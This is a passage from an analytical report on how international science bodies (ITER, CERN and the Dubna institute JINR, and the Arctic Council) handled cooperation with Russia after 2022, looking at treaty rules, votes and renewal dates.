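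### Deliveries during the war

The exemption did not oblige shipping companies to carry the parts, and the EU had barred Russian-registered vessels from its ports. In July 2022 Leonardo Biagioni, deputy chief financial officer of Fusion for Energy, the agency that manages Europe's contribution, said that some Russian shipments were stuck because "we are not finding a way to move items". He expected that the delay would "most likely" affect the project.

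ITER's spokesman disagreed the same day. He told Science|Business that he had seen "remarkably little effect" and that electrical equipment was still arriving overland with only minor delays.

The most important part was poloidal field coil 1, which Russia was due to deliver that spring. In July it was still in St Petersburg, where workers were packing it. Euronews' *Despite tensions, Russia is shipping a giant magnet to France* (2022) reports that it left on 1 November. The coil, one of the reactor's 25 main magnets, is nine metres wide and weighs 200 tonnes, according to Research Professional News' *France-based fusion project is technically exempt from sanctions over the war*.

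So the coil was about half a year late. That is a short delay for a project whose first plasma has slipped from 2025 to 2035, according to the European Parliament's *Discharge 2024*. ITER also had a long history of delays before the war. The EU's auditors still suggested that Russia's involvement would bring delays and higher costs. ITER disputed this, saying that Moscow had assured it of full support, according to Research Professional News' *Moscow “assures us of their full support”, says nuclear fusion project*.

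ITER has an obvious interest in playing down such problems, but its director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, admitted on a visit to Russia in October 2024 that "of course we have some difficulties", giving administration and shipping as examples. He saw no impact on how the project was carried out, according to AFP's *Fusion project with Russia faces 'rough sea'* (2024).

### The question in the European Parliament

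On 26 May 2025 Alice Teodorescu Måwe, a member of the European Parliament from the centre-right European People's Party, put written question E-002001/2025 to the European Commission. In *Russia's involvement in ITER* (Teodorescu Måwe, 2025), she called it deeply problematic that Russia was still an active, full member of the project. Two party colleagues raised the matter with her. According to the KSE Institute's *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor*, they noted that the EU's new plan to end its dependence on Russian nuclear energy was "silent on fusion energy".

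Dan Jørgensen, the energy commissioner, replied in July that only Moscow could decide whether to leave, but that its influence was "minimised", according to Euractiv's summary, carried by Ground News (2025).

The first half of this answer is a fair reading of Article 26, but the second half is harder to accept because Russia can veto the budget, the choice of director-general and the admission of new members. This veto became an issue for Britain in 2023, when it had decided to stay out of the Euratom programme and was considering a looser link with ITER. Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (2023) pointed out that any formal arrangement needed Russia's agreement.

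Teodorescu Måwe and the commissioner also gave different reasons. Teodorescu Måwe had written in the question that excluding one party was impossible in practice without endangering the whole project, which is an argument about dependence. The commissioner replied with a legal argument.

### Closer ties in 2026

Relations between ITER and Russia warmed in 2026. On 4 June Barabaschi signed a cooperation agreement in St Petersburg with the Kurchatov Institute, the nuclear research centre where Soviet physicists built the first tokamak in 1954. The agreement covers exchanging scientific information, joint research programmes, training young scientists and engineers, and joint supervision of doctorates, according to ITER (2026). The institute also made Barabaschi an honorary doctor.

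Three weeks later the ITER Council met, and its members resolved to keep working together, ITER (2026) announced.

A Kurchatov delegation came to France on 15 July to discuss work under the new agreement. One suggestion was to study plasma disruptions, in which the hot gas suddenly escapes control and can damage the machine. The next day Russia's science minister, Valery Falkov, arrived with a delegation of 20 that included the research director of Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. They toured the site and saw Russian gyrotrons and test stands. Falkov called ITER "a unique space of trust", according to ITER (2026).

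In December the Kurchatov Institute's president, Mikhail Kovalchuk, announced that Russians would take a number of posts in ITER's management. According to Prime's *Россия займет ряд мест в управленческой структуре международного реактора ИТЭР* (2026), which carries a report by the state news agency RIA Novosti, he said this had been agreed but did not say with whom. Russia cannot fill such posts on its own, since the Council appoints senior staff on the director-general's proposal. But it has a claim to some of them, because Article 7 calls for an adequate distribution of posts in line with contributions.

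The 2006 agreement obliged the members to tolerate Russia and accept its parts, but it did not require a new research agreement or an honorary doctorate for ITER's director-general.

### Was it the treaty?

ITER's defenders and the European Commission both credit the treaty with keeping Russia in the project. Two serious rival explanations are that Europe could not finish the machine without Russian parts, and that China and India would have blocked Russia's removal whatever the treaty said.

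ITER depended on Russian parts in early 2022. The top magnet was still in St Petersburg, Russia was a key supplier of the superconductor niobium-tin, and the power system for the magnets relied on Russian switches and busbars. The EU wrote its exemption that April, while it was still waiting for the magnet.

But other members might have been able to make most of these parts. Europe was responsible for the other five ring magnets, so its industry could probably have produced the sixth. China already shares the first-wall panels with Russia, and several other members have made superconductor and gyrotrons for ITER. Replacing Russia would have taken years and cost a great deal, but a project already ten years late could have survived it. Europe gave up its Mars mission with Russia in 2022 despite a similar dependence.

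The timing also counts against this explanation. Europe needs Russia less with every part that arrives, and the most important part left Russia in 2022. If need had been the main reason for keeping Russia in, ties should have loosened after that, but they grew closer.

The influence of China and India is harder to separate from that of the treaty. Neither joined the Western sanctions, and both would probably have disliked a precedent that let Western members expel a partner over a war elsewhere. But their veto came from the treaty. Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea all imposed sanctions on Russia, and together they pay about 73 per cent of ITER's construction costs. If the agreement had allowed expulsion by a vote weighted by contributions, those four could well have had enough votes to expel Russia, and China and India could only have protested or threatened to leave.

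Still, such a threat would have mattered, because the two countries together contribute about 18 per cent of the cost, also largely by supplying parts. This rival explanation may therefore be partly right, but nobody has had to test it.

A broader explanation for Russia's continued place in ITER is that the EU has spared Russia's whole nuclear industry from sanctions. *Russia's nuclear industry remains the EU's sanctions exception* (de Briant, 2026) attributes this to Europe's reliance on Russian fuel, conversion and enrichment. ITER benefited from the EU's reluctance to sanction the industry. But being nuclear was not enough to save a project, since Russia lost its place in the Euratom research programme even though the sanctions also exempted civil nuclear research.

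The best direct evidence that the treaty protected cooperation with Russia is that the White House made an exception for international legal obligations in June 2022 and gave ITER as the example. The United States was not bound to stay in ITER, and the US Senate had tried to withdraw from it in 2014 and 2015. But any government that wanted to stay had to accept Russia as a member.

Russia probably remained a member because of the treaty, but the treaty did not guarantee that Russian parts would keep reaching France by truck and ship. European governments had to want the parts enough to exempt them from sanctions.

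### Law or political choice?

Critics say that the Commission is using the law to hide a political choice. Olena Lapenko of DiXi Group, a Ukrainian energy think tank, makes this case in *The unpeaceful atom* (Lapenko, 2026). She argues that ITER has become a sanctions exception that serves the aggressor. In her account, it gives Russia access to superconducting materials, magnets and cryogenics, some of which have military uses, and its privileges and immunities as an international organisation weaken sanctions oversight. Some of the Russian institutes involved also work for the defence sector.

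Her main precedent is CERN, which decided to end its cooperation with Russia. She concludes that the real constraint is institutions' willingness to take political responsibility, "not legal architecture".

CERN is a weak precedent for ITER, as Lapenko partly concedes in writing that it is not a legal analogue. CERN's agreement with Russia was about to expire, so CERN only had to let it lapse, whereas ITER's members had no such date before 2042. The example shows only the undisputed point that a scientific body can break with Russia when the law allows it.

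Her argument about the exemption is stronger. European governments chose to exempt ITER from the EU's sanctions in April 2022. They could have chosen not to, and Russia would then have kept its membership only on paper. "Only Moscow can decide to leave" is true in that the other members cannot expel Russia, but it omits what Europe could do short of expulsion.

The Commission could reply that these lesser steps are also legally risky. Article 20(5) excuses a member that refuses to hand over technology because of its export controls. It much less clearly excuses a host that refuses to let in another member's parts. As host, Europe has duties to the whole project, and blocking Russian parts would have hurt China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States, which were paying for the same machine.

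Article 20(1) of the ITER agreement requires members to use what they receive through the project only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement provides no inspectors to check for military use. Russia has clearly gained from the project. Russia's Sputnik reports that ITER's greatest benefit to the country was a domestic superconductor industry, and Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions* describes a plant in Glazov that can make 30 tonnes of superconductor a year. But Russia built that industry before 2022, so removing Russia from ITER would not have taken the knowledge away. Lapenko's criticism applies more strongly to the new Kurchatov agreement, which opens further exchanges with an institute she names and which the ITER treaty did not require.

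Europe's ambitions for fusion make the question more awkward. Jørgensen visited the site on 7 September 2026 and called fusion "a key strategic technology for Europe", and he wants Europe to be the first to commercialise it, according to ITER's *A key strategic technology for Europe*. Two days later, Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) said Brussels faced a dilemma over its continued reliance on Russian expertise. The European Commission plans to carry on for now. Its *Ex-ante Evaluation* (2025) accompanies a proposal to fund Europe's contribution to ITER from 2028 to 2032.

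### The vote due by 2036

The same rules that protect Russia could soon give it a good deal of power over the project. The agreement expires in 2042, and Article 24 reserves up to the last five years for deactivating the machine. If the first plasma comes in 2035, as now planned, ITER might have only about two years for experiments before deactivation had to begin.

The Council can extend the agreement, but it must decide unanimously at least six years before the expiry, which means by 2036, so Russia and every other member will have a veto. Extensions can total no more than ten years, which would take the agreement to 2052, but the European Parliament's summary gives 2059 as the projected completion date. To go beyond 2052, the members would have to amend the treaty, and Russia would have to ratify the amendment.

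## Agreements with fixed exit dates: CERN, Russia and the Dubna institute

ITER's members have until 2036 to decide whether to extend their agreement. CERN faced a similar decision about Russia less than two years into the war, because its cooperation agreements come up for renewal every five years. It ended its agreement with Russia in November 2024 but kept a very similar one with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), a mostly Russian-funded institute in Dubna, north of Moscow.

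### How the agreements renew themselves

In 2022, CERN's 23 member states funded the laboratory and voted in its governing Council. Russia was only an observer, a status the Council had granted it for its part in building and running the Large Hadron Collider, the world's largest particle accelerator. Observers may attend Council sessions but cannot vote, so Russia lacked the kind of seat it had at ITER and could not veto a decision about itself.

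Russian institutes worked at CERN under a separate contract, an International Cooperation Agreement. CERN first made formal arrangements with the Soviet Union in 1967 and signed agreements with Russia in 1993 and 2019, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024). Under this framework, particular institutes take part in individual experiments through memoranda of understanding.

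The agreements normally run for five years and then renew automatically, as CERN (2023) explained when it announced the end of its agreement with Russia. Either party can prevent the five-year renewal by giving the other written notice at least six months before the agreement expires. CERN and its partners therefore have one chance every five years to decline renewal.

Three of these agreements came into question after the invasion. Their terms all happened to end within seven months of each other.

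| Partner | Agreement dates from | Last moment for notice | End of the term | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | 1994 | Late December 2023 | 27 June 2024 | Terminated |
| Russia | 2019 | End of May 2024 | 30 November 2024 | Terminated |
| JINR | 2010 | Late July 2024 | 27 January 2025 | Renewed for five years |

The timing depended a lot on luck. Russia's agreement was just over two years old when the war began, and its first term had almost three years left. If it had been due for renewal in late 2022, CERN would probably have ended it then, since the Council was ready by June of that year to announce that CERN would leave.

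### The freeze and the announcement

The Council met in an extraordinary session on 8 March 2022, twelve days after the invasion. It suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutions (CERN, 2022). The decision required a two-thirds majority of all member states, as the Council's rules also require for granting observer status. According to The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024), CERN had sanctioned a country only once before, in 1992, when it followed a UN Security Council resolution against Yugoslavia.

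When the Council met again on 25 March, CERN's managers had already in effect stopped all exchanges of money, materials and staff with Russia and Belarus. The Council endorsed this and added three measures, listed in the second resolution (CERN, 2022). CERN scientists would leave the scientific committees of Russian and Belarusian institutes, and scientists from those institutes would leave CERN's. Joint events would stop, and CERN would give no new association contracts to people from these institutes. These decisions needed only a simple majority of the members voting.

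The stop on new contracts probably mattered most in the long run, because visiting physicists need a contract to work at CERN. Those who already had one could stay, so the agreement with Russia survived in practice for hundreds of people, but nobody could replace them when they left.

In the same resolution, the Council said it would decide in June whether to suspend the cooperation agreements themselves, along with the memoranda for each experiment. Suspension could have excluded Russian institutes from the collider experiments in the summer of 2022. The Council took a milder step on 16 June, declaring in *Decision-Making in Respect of Renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) that it intended to terminate the agreement with Russia at its expiry date, but could still decide otherwise in light of events in Ukraine. It made the same declaration about Belarus.

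Fabiola Gianotti, then CERN's director-general, said this left "the door ajar" for later collaboration, according to Research Professional News' *Cooperation agreements will not be renewed after 2024 expiry*.

The exit date gave the member states a third option besides suspending the agreement or keeping it. They could announce the break in June 2022 and carry it out more than two years later. The Geneva Observer reports that diplomats in Geneva mostly expected a short war at that point. If they had been right, CERN might never have had to end the agreement.

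The Council might have hesitated even without an expiry date to wait for, because it had asked for an analysis of the full consequences of a suspension and the experiments still relied on many Russian specialists. But without that date, it would have had to choose between an immediate break and an indefinite freeze, and it is hard to say which it would have chosen.

### Seventeen votes

Under tacit renewal, an agreement continues unless a party cancels it, so letting it expire takes a deliberate act. To end the agreement with Russia in 2024, the CERN Council had to vote to give notice, which required the support of two-thirds of its members.

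The Council was due to decide on 6 October 2023 but postponed the vote until 15 December, mainly because of how a break would affect individual scientists. The urgent deadline was for giving notice to Belarus, on about 27 December. Notice to Russia could have waited until the end of May, although the Geneva Observer places the vote just before the Russian deadline. The Council nevertheless dealt with both countries together. According to CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Fourteenth Session of the Council* (2023), it terminated the two agreements, all related protocols and the memoranda for the experiments.

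The ballot was secret, but The Geneva Observer obtained the result. Seventeen members voted to end the cooperation, and Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained.

The motion passed with 17 votes, one more than the 16 needed for two-thirds of the 23 members. The newspaper calls this majority overwhelming, and nobody voted against, but an abstention has the same effect as a no when the rule counts all members. If two more governments had abstained, the motion would have failed, and Russia's agreement would have renewed automatically until November 2029 unless the Council had tried again by the end of May.

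| Council session | Majority needed | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2022 | Two-thirds of all members | Suspend Russia's observer status, start no new collaborations | Adopted |
| 25 March 2022 | Simple majority of members voting | Stop joint committees, joint events and new contracts with Russia and Belarus | Adopted |
| 16 June 2022 | Two-thirds of all members | Declare the intention to end the Russian and Belarusian agreements at expiry | Adopted |
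| 16 June 2022 | Simple majority of members voting | Review the JINR agreement before its notice date | Adopted |
| 15 December 2023 | Two-thirds of all members | End the Russian and Belarusian agreements in 2024 | Adopted with 17 votes of 23 |
| June 2024 | Two-thirds of all members | End the JINR agreement in January 2025 | Failed with 13 votes of 23 |

CERN broke no promise to Russia, because it used an exit that both sides had agreed to. Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, called the decision politically motivated and "absolutely unacceptable", but she did not accuse CERN of breaching the agreement in the remarks quoted by World Nuclear News. The ministry later recorded the agreement as terminated on 1 December 2024, according to TASS's *Russia-CERN cooperation agreement terminated on December 1*.

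### Employer, not passport

CERN's break with Russia applied to institutes, and the Council affirmed in the December 2023 resolution that its measures did not affect Russian nationals who belonged to institutes elsewhere. A Russian physicist with a post in Hamburg could therefore keep working at the collider, while a physicist with a post in Novosibirsk could not, whatever their nationality.

Sasha Glazov comes from Dubna and works at DESY, the German particle physics laboratory in Hamburg. He publicly opposed the sanctions, although they did not end his own access to CERN.

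This rule meant that individual scientists could stay if another employer was found for them. Those who lost their connection with CERN also lost their visas and had to leave the region. Joachim Mnich, CERN's director for research and computing, spoke of a few dozen who could not go back to Russia or did not want to. Some had signed statements against the Russian government. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that the laboratory also gave priority to people it needed to run the accelerator or the experiments. About 90 scientists found posts in Europe or the United States and could stay. A much smaller number were still looking when the agreement ended.

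The long wait thinned out the Russian presence well before the last day.

| When | Scientists from Russian institutes at CERN |
|---|---|
| Before the invasion | About 1,000 |
| August 2023 | About 850, including Belarusians |
| December 2023 | About 500, including Belarusians |
| Summer 2024 | More than 400 |

The figures come from different counts and are not exactly comparable. The first includes several hundred people from JINR, and the last, from Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*, is the number of researchers that the end of the Russian agreement would affect. Still, it seems clear that the break in November 2024 affected fewer than half as many people as a break in March 2022 would have. The others had changed employer, returned home or gone elsewhere.

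Students suffered most. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave. CERN let them keep access to its data for one year to finish their theses, and Mnich said that it would see whether it could extend this. But CERN had admitted nobody new from Russian institutes since March 2022, so young physicists in Russia had no way to join. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* quotes a Russian scientist who said that the hundred or so people with long experience at CERN would find jobs in Europe, but that young people had no prospects in Russia in the most advanced experimental physics.

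### Names on papers

Papers from the large collider experiments carry long lists of authors and their institutes. After the invasion, some Russian institutes issued statements supporting it, which the CERN Council condemned in March 2022. The experimental teams then had to decide whether to keep listing Russian institutes alongside all the others, including Ukrainian ones. In spring 2023 they decided to leave the Russian institutes out, Physics Today reports.

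The physicists could still be authors. The experiments applied the affiliation rule to author lists too, which let them credit the people who had done the work without recognizing their institutes.

John Ellis, a theorist who worked at CERN for 38 years, told The Geneva Observer that people who contribute to a result have, by scientific tradition, a right to sign it. He feared that Russian colleagues would lose that right along with their access to the data. CERN treats them like anyone else who leaves a collaboration, whatever their nationality, by keeping them on its publications for one year. That meets part of his objection, but someone who built a detector component or wrote analysis software that is still in use in 2027 gets no credit for it on new papers.

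### A bill CERN could afford

Russia had promised to help maintain the experiments and to supply parts for the upgrade of the accelerator and detectors. According to Mnich, CERN and its partners now have to cover 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for maintenance and operation, plus 50 million francs, spread over time, for the parts. In March 2024 the Council was already discussing how to make up the shortfall, as CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Sixteenth Session of the Council* (2024) records.

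This is an annoyance for a laboratory with 23 member states. Russia's most valuable contributions were already installed in the tunnel. For one of the detectors, manufacturers melted down more than a million brass shell casings left over from the Soviet Navy and machined the brass into parts, which arrived in 2002 and 2003. At ITER, by contrast, the top magnet was still in St Petersburg in early 2022.

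CERN's remaining dependence was on people. In 2023 its managers told the Council in confidence that 55 of the Russian and Belarusian scientists were "mission critical" for running the collider, so the member states knew that an abrupt break could damage it. But physicists, unlike a magnet factory, can change employers, so CERN could end this dependence given enough time.

Teams on ATLAS, one of the collider's main experiments, used the time before the exit date to move Russian tasks and know-how to other institutes. The Institute of Nuclear Physics in Novosibirsk described a similar handover, which it expected to finish by November 2024. Mnich's "personal feeling" was that CERN had spread the knowledge successfully in most cases, though he allowed there might be exceptions "where science will suffer". He was partly responsible for the handover, so he had reason to be positive about it. But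 CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Twenty-Fifth Session of the Council* (2025) records stable running and excellent availability for the collider in 2025, the first full year without the Russian institutes.

Some people in Moscow welcomed the end of the agreement. Mikhail Kovalchuk, the Kurchatov Institute president who later announced Russian posts in ITER's management, said in March 2024 that most Russian specialists at CERN were his employees and that getting them back was "basically a gift". He was content to have fewer Russians at CERN, although he wanted more at ITER, which is also an international project. He may only have been trying to make a decision that Russia could not change look good.

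### The institute in Dubna

Eleven states, including the Soviet Union, its European allies, China and North Korea, founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna in 1956 as the socialist counterpart to CERN. JINR is an intergovernmental organisation, so its members are states and it is legally separate from Russia. It exchanged staff and equipment with CERN throughout the Cold War. In December 2014, nine months after Russia annexed Crimea, the two organisations granted each other observer status, according to CERN Courier's *CERN-JINR reciprocal observers* (2015).

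In practice JINR has become steadily more Russian. The most detailed account is by Tetiana Hryn'ova, a physicist from Ukraine who works on ATLAS for France's national research agency and wants CERN to cut its ties with the institute. Her *Potemkin village of Russian science* (2024) reports that the Soviet Union paid 47.25 per cent of JINR's budget and that Russia was paying over 80 per cent by 2022. By 2024, four of the 16 member states (North Korea, Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia) had suspended participation. Poland, Czechia and Ukraine had stopped taking part in 2022. Of the founding states, only Mongolia and Russia, as the Soviet Union's successor, were still fully active. According to Physics Today, 93 per cent of the staff are from Russia.

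Hryn'ova is a party to the dispute, but CERN's Council does not disagree with her main point. In its June 2022 resolution on JINR, the Council noted that the Russian government provides most of the institute's funding and has close ties to it. That resolution and the one on Russia are both titled *Decision-Making in Respect of Renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022).

Both agreements also run for five-year terms and renew automatically unless a party gives six months' notice. Yet the Council treated them differently from that day on. It declared that it intended to terminate the agreement with Russia, but said only that it would review the agreement with JINR well before the notice date.

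### Thirteen votes

The review led to a vote in June 2024. Borys Grynyov, who represents Ukraine on the CERN Council, argued in the press that the agreement gave Moscow a back door into CERN's research. A week before the vote, Vladimir Putin visited Dubna and praised the institute's importance for Russia's security, which is unlikely to have helped its case. Hryn'ova circulated Putin's remarks on a CERN mailing list.

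Thirteen of the 23 members voted to end the agreement, according to T-invariant, the Russian science outlet whose article Meduza republished. They needed 16 votes. T-invariant's sources also say a first attempt failed in March 2024 because Germany abstained. CERN's official summary of the March session records no decision on JINR, which is consistent with their account but does not confirm it.

Many countries abstained in June, and Swissinfo found only one, Hungary, that clearly opposed the break. If both reports are right, thirteen governments voted to leave, one voted to stay and nine abstained. The Council failed to decide to terminate the agreement, which therefore continued under its renewal clause. CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Seventeenth Session of the Council* (2024) describes this less exactly, saying that the Council "decided not to terminate" the agreement.

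The official record contains no reason for the exception. CERN's spokesman, Arnaud Marsollier, said that JINR was an international organisation like CERN, in which several countries do research together. László Lengyel, Hungary's member of the Council, said his vote was not political and that he wanted to continue a collaboration that worked well. Scientists who supported the agreement, including Hannes Jung, a retired DESY physicist who helped to found the Science4Peace Forum, wanted to keep a channel of communication open. Grynyov replied that JINR was international in name only and that some of its research also had military uses.

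JINR's status as an intergovernmental organisation gave it no right to a renewal. Article VIII of CERN's founding convention allows cooperation with intergovernmental organisations and other institutions alike, and the Council cited it as the basis for both the Russian and the JINR agreements. The status protected JINR politically, because a government could vote in December to break with the Russian state and still argue in June that JINR was different. At least four governments must have drawn some such distinction, since 17 voted to end the Russian agreement and only 13 voted to end JINR's.

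Some of them may also have been protecting their own links with Dubna. Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia are members of both CERN and JINR, and JINR lists Germany, Hungary, Italy and Serbia as associates. Four of the six countries that abstained on Russia in December 2023 are among these seven. The overlap is suggestive, but the ballots were secret, and the three full members had suspended their participation in JINR, so they don't seem to have been strongly attached to it.

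The voting rule mattered more than either explanation. More than half of CERN's members wanted to end the JINR agreement, so a simple-majority rule would have ended it whatever the institute's legal status. The default mattered just as much. If the agreements had expired unless two-thirds of members voted to prolong them, JINR's would have ended in January 2025, and Russia's would have ended two months earlier without any vote. A fixed exit date lets members lawfully end an agreement at a known time, but whether it ends depends on which side has to win the vote.

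### What JINR may still do

The Council's March 2022 measures against JINR remain in place despite the renewal, according to *News from the June 2024 CERN Council Session* (Gianotti, 2024).

| Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|
| Continuing existing joint work | New joint projects |
| Work at CERN by JINR scientists who were already involved | Contracts for newcomers from JINR |
| Keeping the agreement itself in force | Joint events and seats on each other's scientific committees |
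| | Observer status at each other's governing bodies |

Marsollier called the remaining relations symbolic, but JINR's director, Grigory Trubnikov, said after the renewal that the institute was keeping all its obligations and that 180 of its employees were working with CERN, according to JINR. Marsollier was answering critics of the exception, while Trubnikov wanted to show that his institute was not isolated. If 180 is roughly right, the cooperation continues in practice, at perhaps half its earlier size or less, and it will shrink further as people retire.

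Physicists had hoped that Russians from other institutes could return to CERN under a neutral affiliation with JINR. Kovalchuk forbade his own staff to try this and called the idea a veiled Western scheme. A senior ATLAS physicist told T-invariant that Kovalchuk's opposition had left the agreement "effectively neutered", but that probably overstates his influence. CERN had stopped admitting newcomers from JINR in March 2022, so it had largely closed the route two years before Kovalchuk spoke.

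### The next date

CERN and JINR signed their agreement on 28 January 2010, according to CERN (2010), and it has renewed every five years since. The current term therefore ends on 27 January 2030, and the agreement will renew again unless either party gives notice by late July 2029. The CERN Council's last regular session before that deadline will probably be in June 2029.

There is no sign that the Council plans to act sooner. The record of its December 2025 session has no item on Russia or JINR, though the Council agreed that CERN should join an international coalition to support Ukrainian science. In March 2026 it considered Ukraine's financial contribution to the laboratory, according to a resolution published by CERN (2026). *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe* (Hryn'ova, 2026) reports that the JINR agreement was still in force that month, with the restrictions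 in place.

Ukraine put JINR under sanctions in August 2025, and Hryn'ova defends the decision by pointing to the institute's links with arms makers in Dubna. Japan has sanctioned Russia, but its main accelerator laboratory, KEK, signed a new agreement with JINR in February 2026 for more academic exchange and joint projects, according to JINR (2026). JINR's international status evidently still makes it an acceptable partner for some institutes in countries that have sanctioned Russia.

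The number of votes needed to end the agreement at CERN has risen slightly. Estonia joined in 2024 and Slovenia in 2025, so CERN's *Our Member States* now lists 25 members, and a two-thirds majority requires 17 votes. If the thirteen governments that voted to end the agreement in 2024 did so again and both newcomers joined them, they would still be two votes short.

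## Political forums and joint fisheries science in the Arctic

Seven of the eight member states of the Arctic Council, the main forum for governments in the far north, halted its work one week after Russia, the eighth member, invaded Ukraine in 2022. They could not have voted to suspend Russia because the Council decides by consensus. CERN does hold votes, and its agreement with Dubna survived in 2024 because the motion to end it fell three votes short.

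Norway was one of the seven, but it kept up another arrangement with Russia. Scientists from both countries estimate how many cod live in the Barents Sea, and officials then divide the catch. The two countries have agreed on a quota in every year of the war.

### A forum founded on a declaration

The Arctic Council's members are Canada, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Russia, Sweden and the United States. Denmark also represents Greenland and the Faroe Islands. The eight founded the Council in 1996 with the Ottawa Declaration, a political statement that creates no legal obligations. Koivurova and Shibata (2023) report in *Russia's aggression against Ukraine and "Arctic exceptionalism"* that Canada had proposed a full international organisation at the time. In 2013 Finland suggested negotiating a treaty for the Council, and the other members rejected the idea outright.

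The Arctic Council deals with the environment and sustainable development, but not military security. Organisations of the Arctic's Indigenous peoples take part in its meetings alongside the governments, though only the governments make decisions. The chair rotates every two years, and Russia had held it since May 2021.

The Arctic Council's six permanent working groups of experts do most of its practical work, and at the start of 2022 they had almost 130 projects. One group, the Arctic Monitoring and Assessment Programme (AMAP), compiles evidence on pollution and climate change. Another prepares for emergencies such as oil spills.

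### The pause and the partial return

On 3 March 2022 the seven Arctic Council members other than Russia announced that they would not travel to Russia for Council meetings and were pausing their participation in all meetings of the Council and its subsidiary bodies (Global Affairs Canada, *Joint statement on Arctic Council cooperation following Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, 2022). The pause also stopped the working groups. Russia objected that the Council should stay out of conflicts elsewhere, and carried on with its chairmanship programme at home.

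The seven resumed some of the work on 8 June, but only on projects without Russian participation. These came from a work plan that all eight states had approved in Reykjavik in 2021, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement on limited resumption of Arctic Council cooperation* (2022). Because Russia had already consented to the plan, the seven did not need a new consensus.

The next obstacle was handing over the chair. Russia was due to host a meeting of ministers in spring 2023 and pass the chairmanship to Norway, but Western ministers seemed very unlikely to attend. Russian and Norwegian officials settled the matter in discreet talks, and Norway took over in May 2023. That September, Norway persuaded the members to let the working groups communicate with Russia in writing. From 2024 the groups could again meet on a regular schedule, but only online, according to a paper by Balton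 and Haig for Harvard's Belfer Center. The Western members still ruled out any political-level contact with Russia.

Russia also put some pressure on the other members, without leaving the Arctic Council. On 14 February 2024 it suspended its annual payments to the Council until "real work" resumed with all members, according to the Belfer Center's *The Future of Arctic Council Innovation*.

### The Council in late 2026

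Denmark has chaired the Arctic Council since 2025 and has put Greenlanders in charge. *Greenland reflects on 30 years shaping Arctic cooperation* (Ophaug, 2026) reports that Greenland's foreign minister, Múte Bourup Egede, led the chairmanship when the Council turned 30 in September 2026. Kenneth Høegh, an agronomist from southern Greenland, runs the work at official level. ArcticToday reports that official meetings stopped in March 2022 and have not resumed, but that experts from all eight states, including Russia, still meet online in the working groups.

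These online meetings produce results. In spring 2025 AMAP published three reports, on climate change, microplastics and radioactivity. Researchers from Norway, Russia and the United States discussed the radioactivity report at a virtual round table and agreed on its conclusions. AMAP's executive secretary, Rolf Rødven, told High North News that the Council was "live and kicking". His position gives him an interest in saying so, but a joint Russian-American text on Arctic radioactivity is good evidence for his claim.

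However, taking part has become dangerous for some Russians. *Arctic Technical Cooperation Amid Geopolitical Fragmentation* (Conway, 2026) describes the case of Aleksei Dudarev, a public health researcher who contributed to AMAP's work. Russia arrested him for treason, alleging that the research had helped Norwegian intelligence. A September 2025 law also lets the Russian security services monitor contacts between scientific institutions and foreigners. Russian scientists would therefore have good reason to be careful even if Western states lifted all their restrictions.

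*Revitalizing the Arctic Council* (Balton and Haig, 2026) blames the Council's decline on both the war and the policies of the second Trump administration. President Trump has repeatedly threatened to annex Canada, a member of the Council, and Greenland, whose foreign minister chairs it.

The Russian government says it wants the Arctic Council back. In September 2026 a foreign ministry official denied that Russia was looking for a substitute, according to Sputnik's *Russia Not Seeking to Replace Arctic Council With Other Platforms* (2026). In December Irina Strelnikova, who heads an Arctic research centre at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, told Sputnik that the Council was still the only forum for all eight Arctic states. She thought real dialogue was very unlikely to restart soon, but said this was not Russia's fault. Experts still work together through the Council, but for governments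 it is mostly a formality.

### Easy to pause, hard to dissolve

The Arctic Council was easy to stop because its members had no legal obligation to attend. Each of the seven members other than Russia could decide by itself to stop attending. Once all seven had done so, the Council could not make decisions, because it needs every member's agreement.

Removing Russia or dissolving the Council would have required Russia's consent, and Russia held the chair, which convenes the meetings. Koivurova and Shibata point out that the other seven states kept within these rules. They issued a joint statement about their own conduct, without presenting it as a Council decision or claiming to have suspended Russia.

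The consensus rule cannot be the whole explanation, because governments ignored a similar rule elsewhere. The Council of the Baltic Sea States was also established by a declaration and decides by consensus. On 3 March 2022, the same day as the Arctic statement, its other members declared they would suspend Russia from its proceedings, work and projects. Russia withdrew on 17 May. The forum's terms of reference had no withdrawal procedure, but the other members noted Russia's decision and carried on.

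The difference is probably that the Baltic states could do without Russia, which has only a small part of the Baltic coast. Russia has about half of the Arctic's coastline, territory and population, so an Arctic Council without it would have covered only about half the region. The other seven members therefore had a reason to respect the consensus rule, and Russia had a reason to stay in the only body that brings all eight Arctic states together.

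The lack of a treaty may have helped the Council to recover. Its members restarted it in small steps, first with some projects, then letters, then video calls, and no parliament had to ratify anything. Koivurova and Shibata, however, expected treaty-based cooperation to hold up better than forums founded on declarations, because a state needs strong legal grounds to suspend a treaty. Most Arctic treaties with Russia did stay in force, but one written especially for scientists helped them very little.

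### A science treaty that did little for fieldwork

The same eight governments signed the Agreement on Enhancing International Arctic Scientific Cooperation in Fairbanks, Alaska, on 11 May 2017. It took effect on 23 May 2018, according to the U.S. Arctic Research Commission's *A legally binding Arctic Scientific Cooperation Agreement*. Unlike the Ottawa Declaration, the agreement is legally binding.

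The *Agreement on Enhancing International Arctic Scientific Cooperation* deals with the practical obstacles that field scientists face. Someone who drills permafrost in Siberia needs a visa, permission to bring instruments in and take samples out, a station to work from and access to earlier data. The table shows what governments promised, according to the U.S. Arctic Research Commission's copy of the full text.

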